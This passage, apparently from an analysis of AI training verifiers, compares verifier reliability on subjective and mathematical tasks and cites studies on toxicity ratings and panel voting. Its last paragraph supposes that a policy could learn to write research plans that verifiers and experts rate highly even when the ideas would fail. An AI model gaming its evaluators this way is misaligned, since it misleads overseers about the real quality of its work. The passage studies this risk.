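There is some direct evidence that verifiers become less reliable as tasks become more subjective. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared models' ratings of sentences with human ratings on a seven-point scale. People disagreed more about toxicity than about sentiment, and the models' average error exceeded half a point in 83% of set-ups for toxicity but only 3% for sentiment.

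Methods for measuring quality can also work in mathematics but fail elsewhere. When Hossain and colleagues treated a panel's votes as independent, they wrongly found strong evidence of a difference in 28% of simulated comparisons of whether answers stayed on topic and 22% of those of factual accuracy. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of comparisons. The lower rate may partly reflect how clear-cut the mathematical comparisons were, which comparisons of essay quality rarely are.

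For essays, the biases towards "too high" probably outweigh those towards "too low", because a verifier has little to look up and can't settle the grade by calculation. In medicine, either could be stronger, because access to guidelines helps only if the reward gives enough weight to accuracy.

Judging a research idea is closer to grading an essay until someone runs the experiment. Before then, neither the verifier nor the experts who audit it can check whether the idea works, so a policy could learn to write plans that both rate highly even if the ideas would fail.
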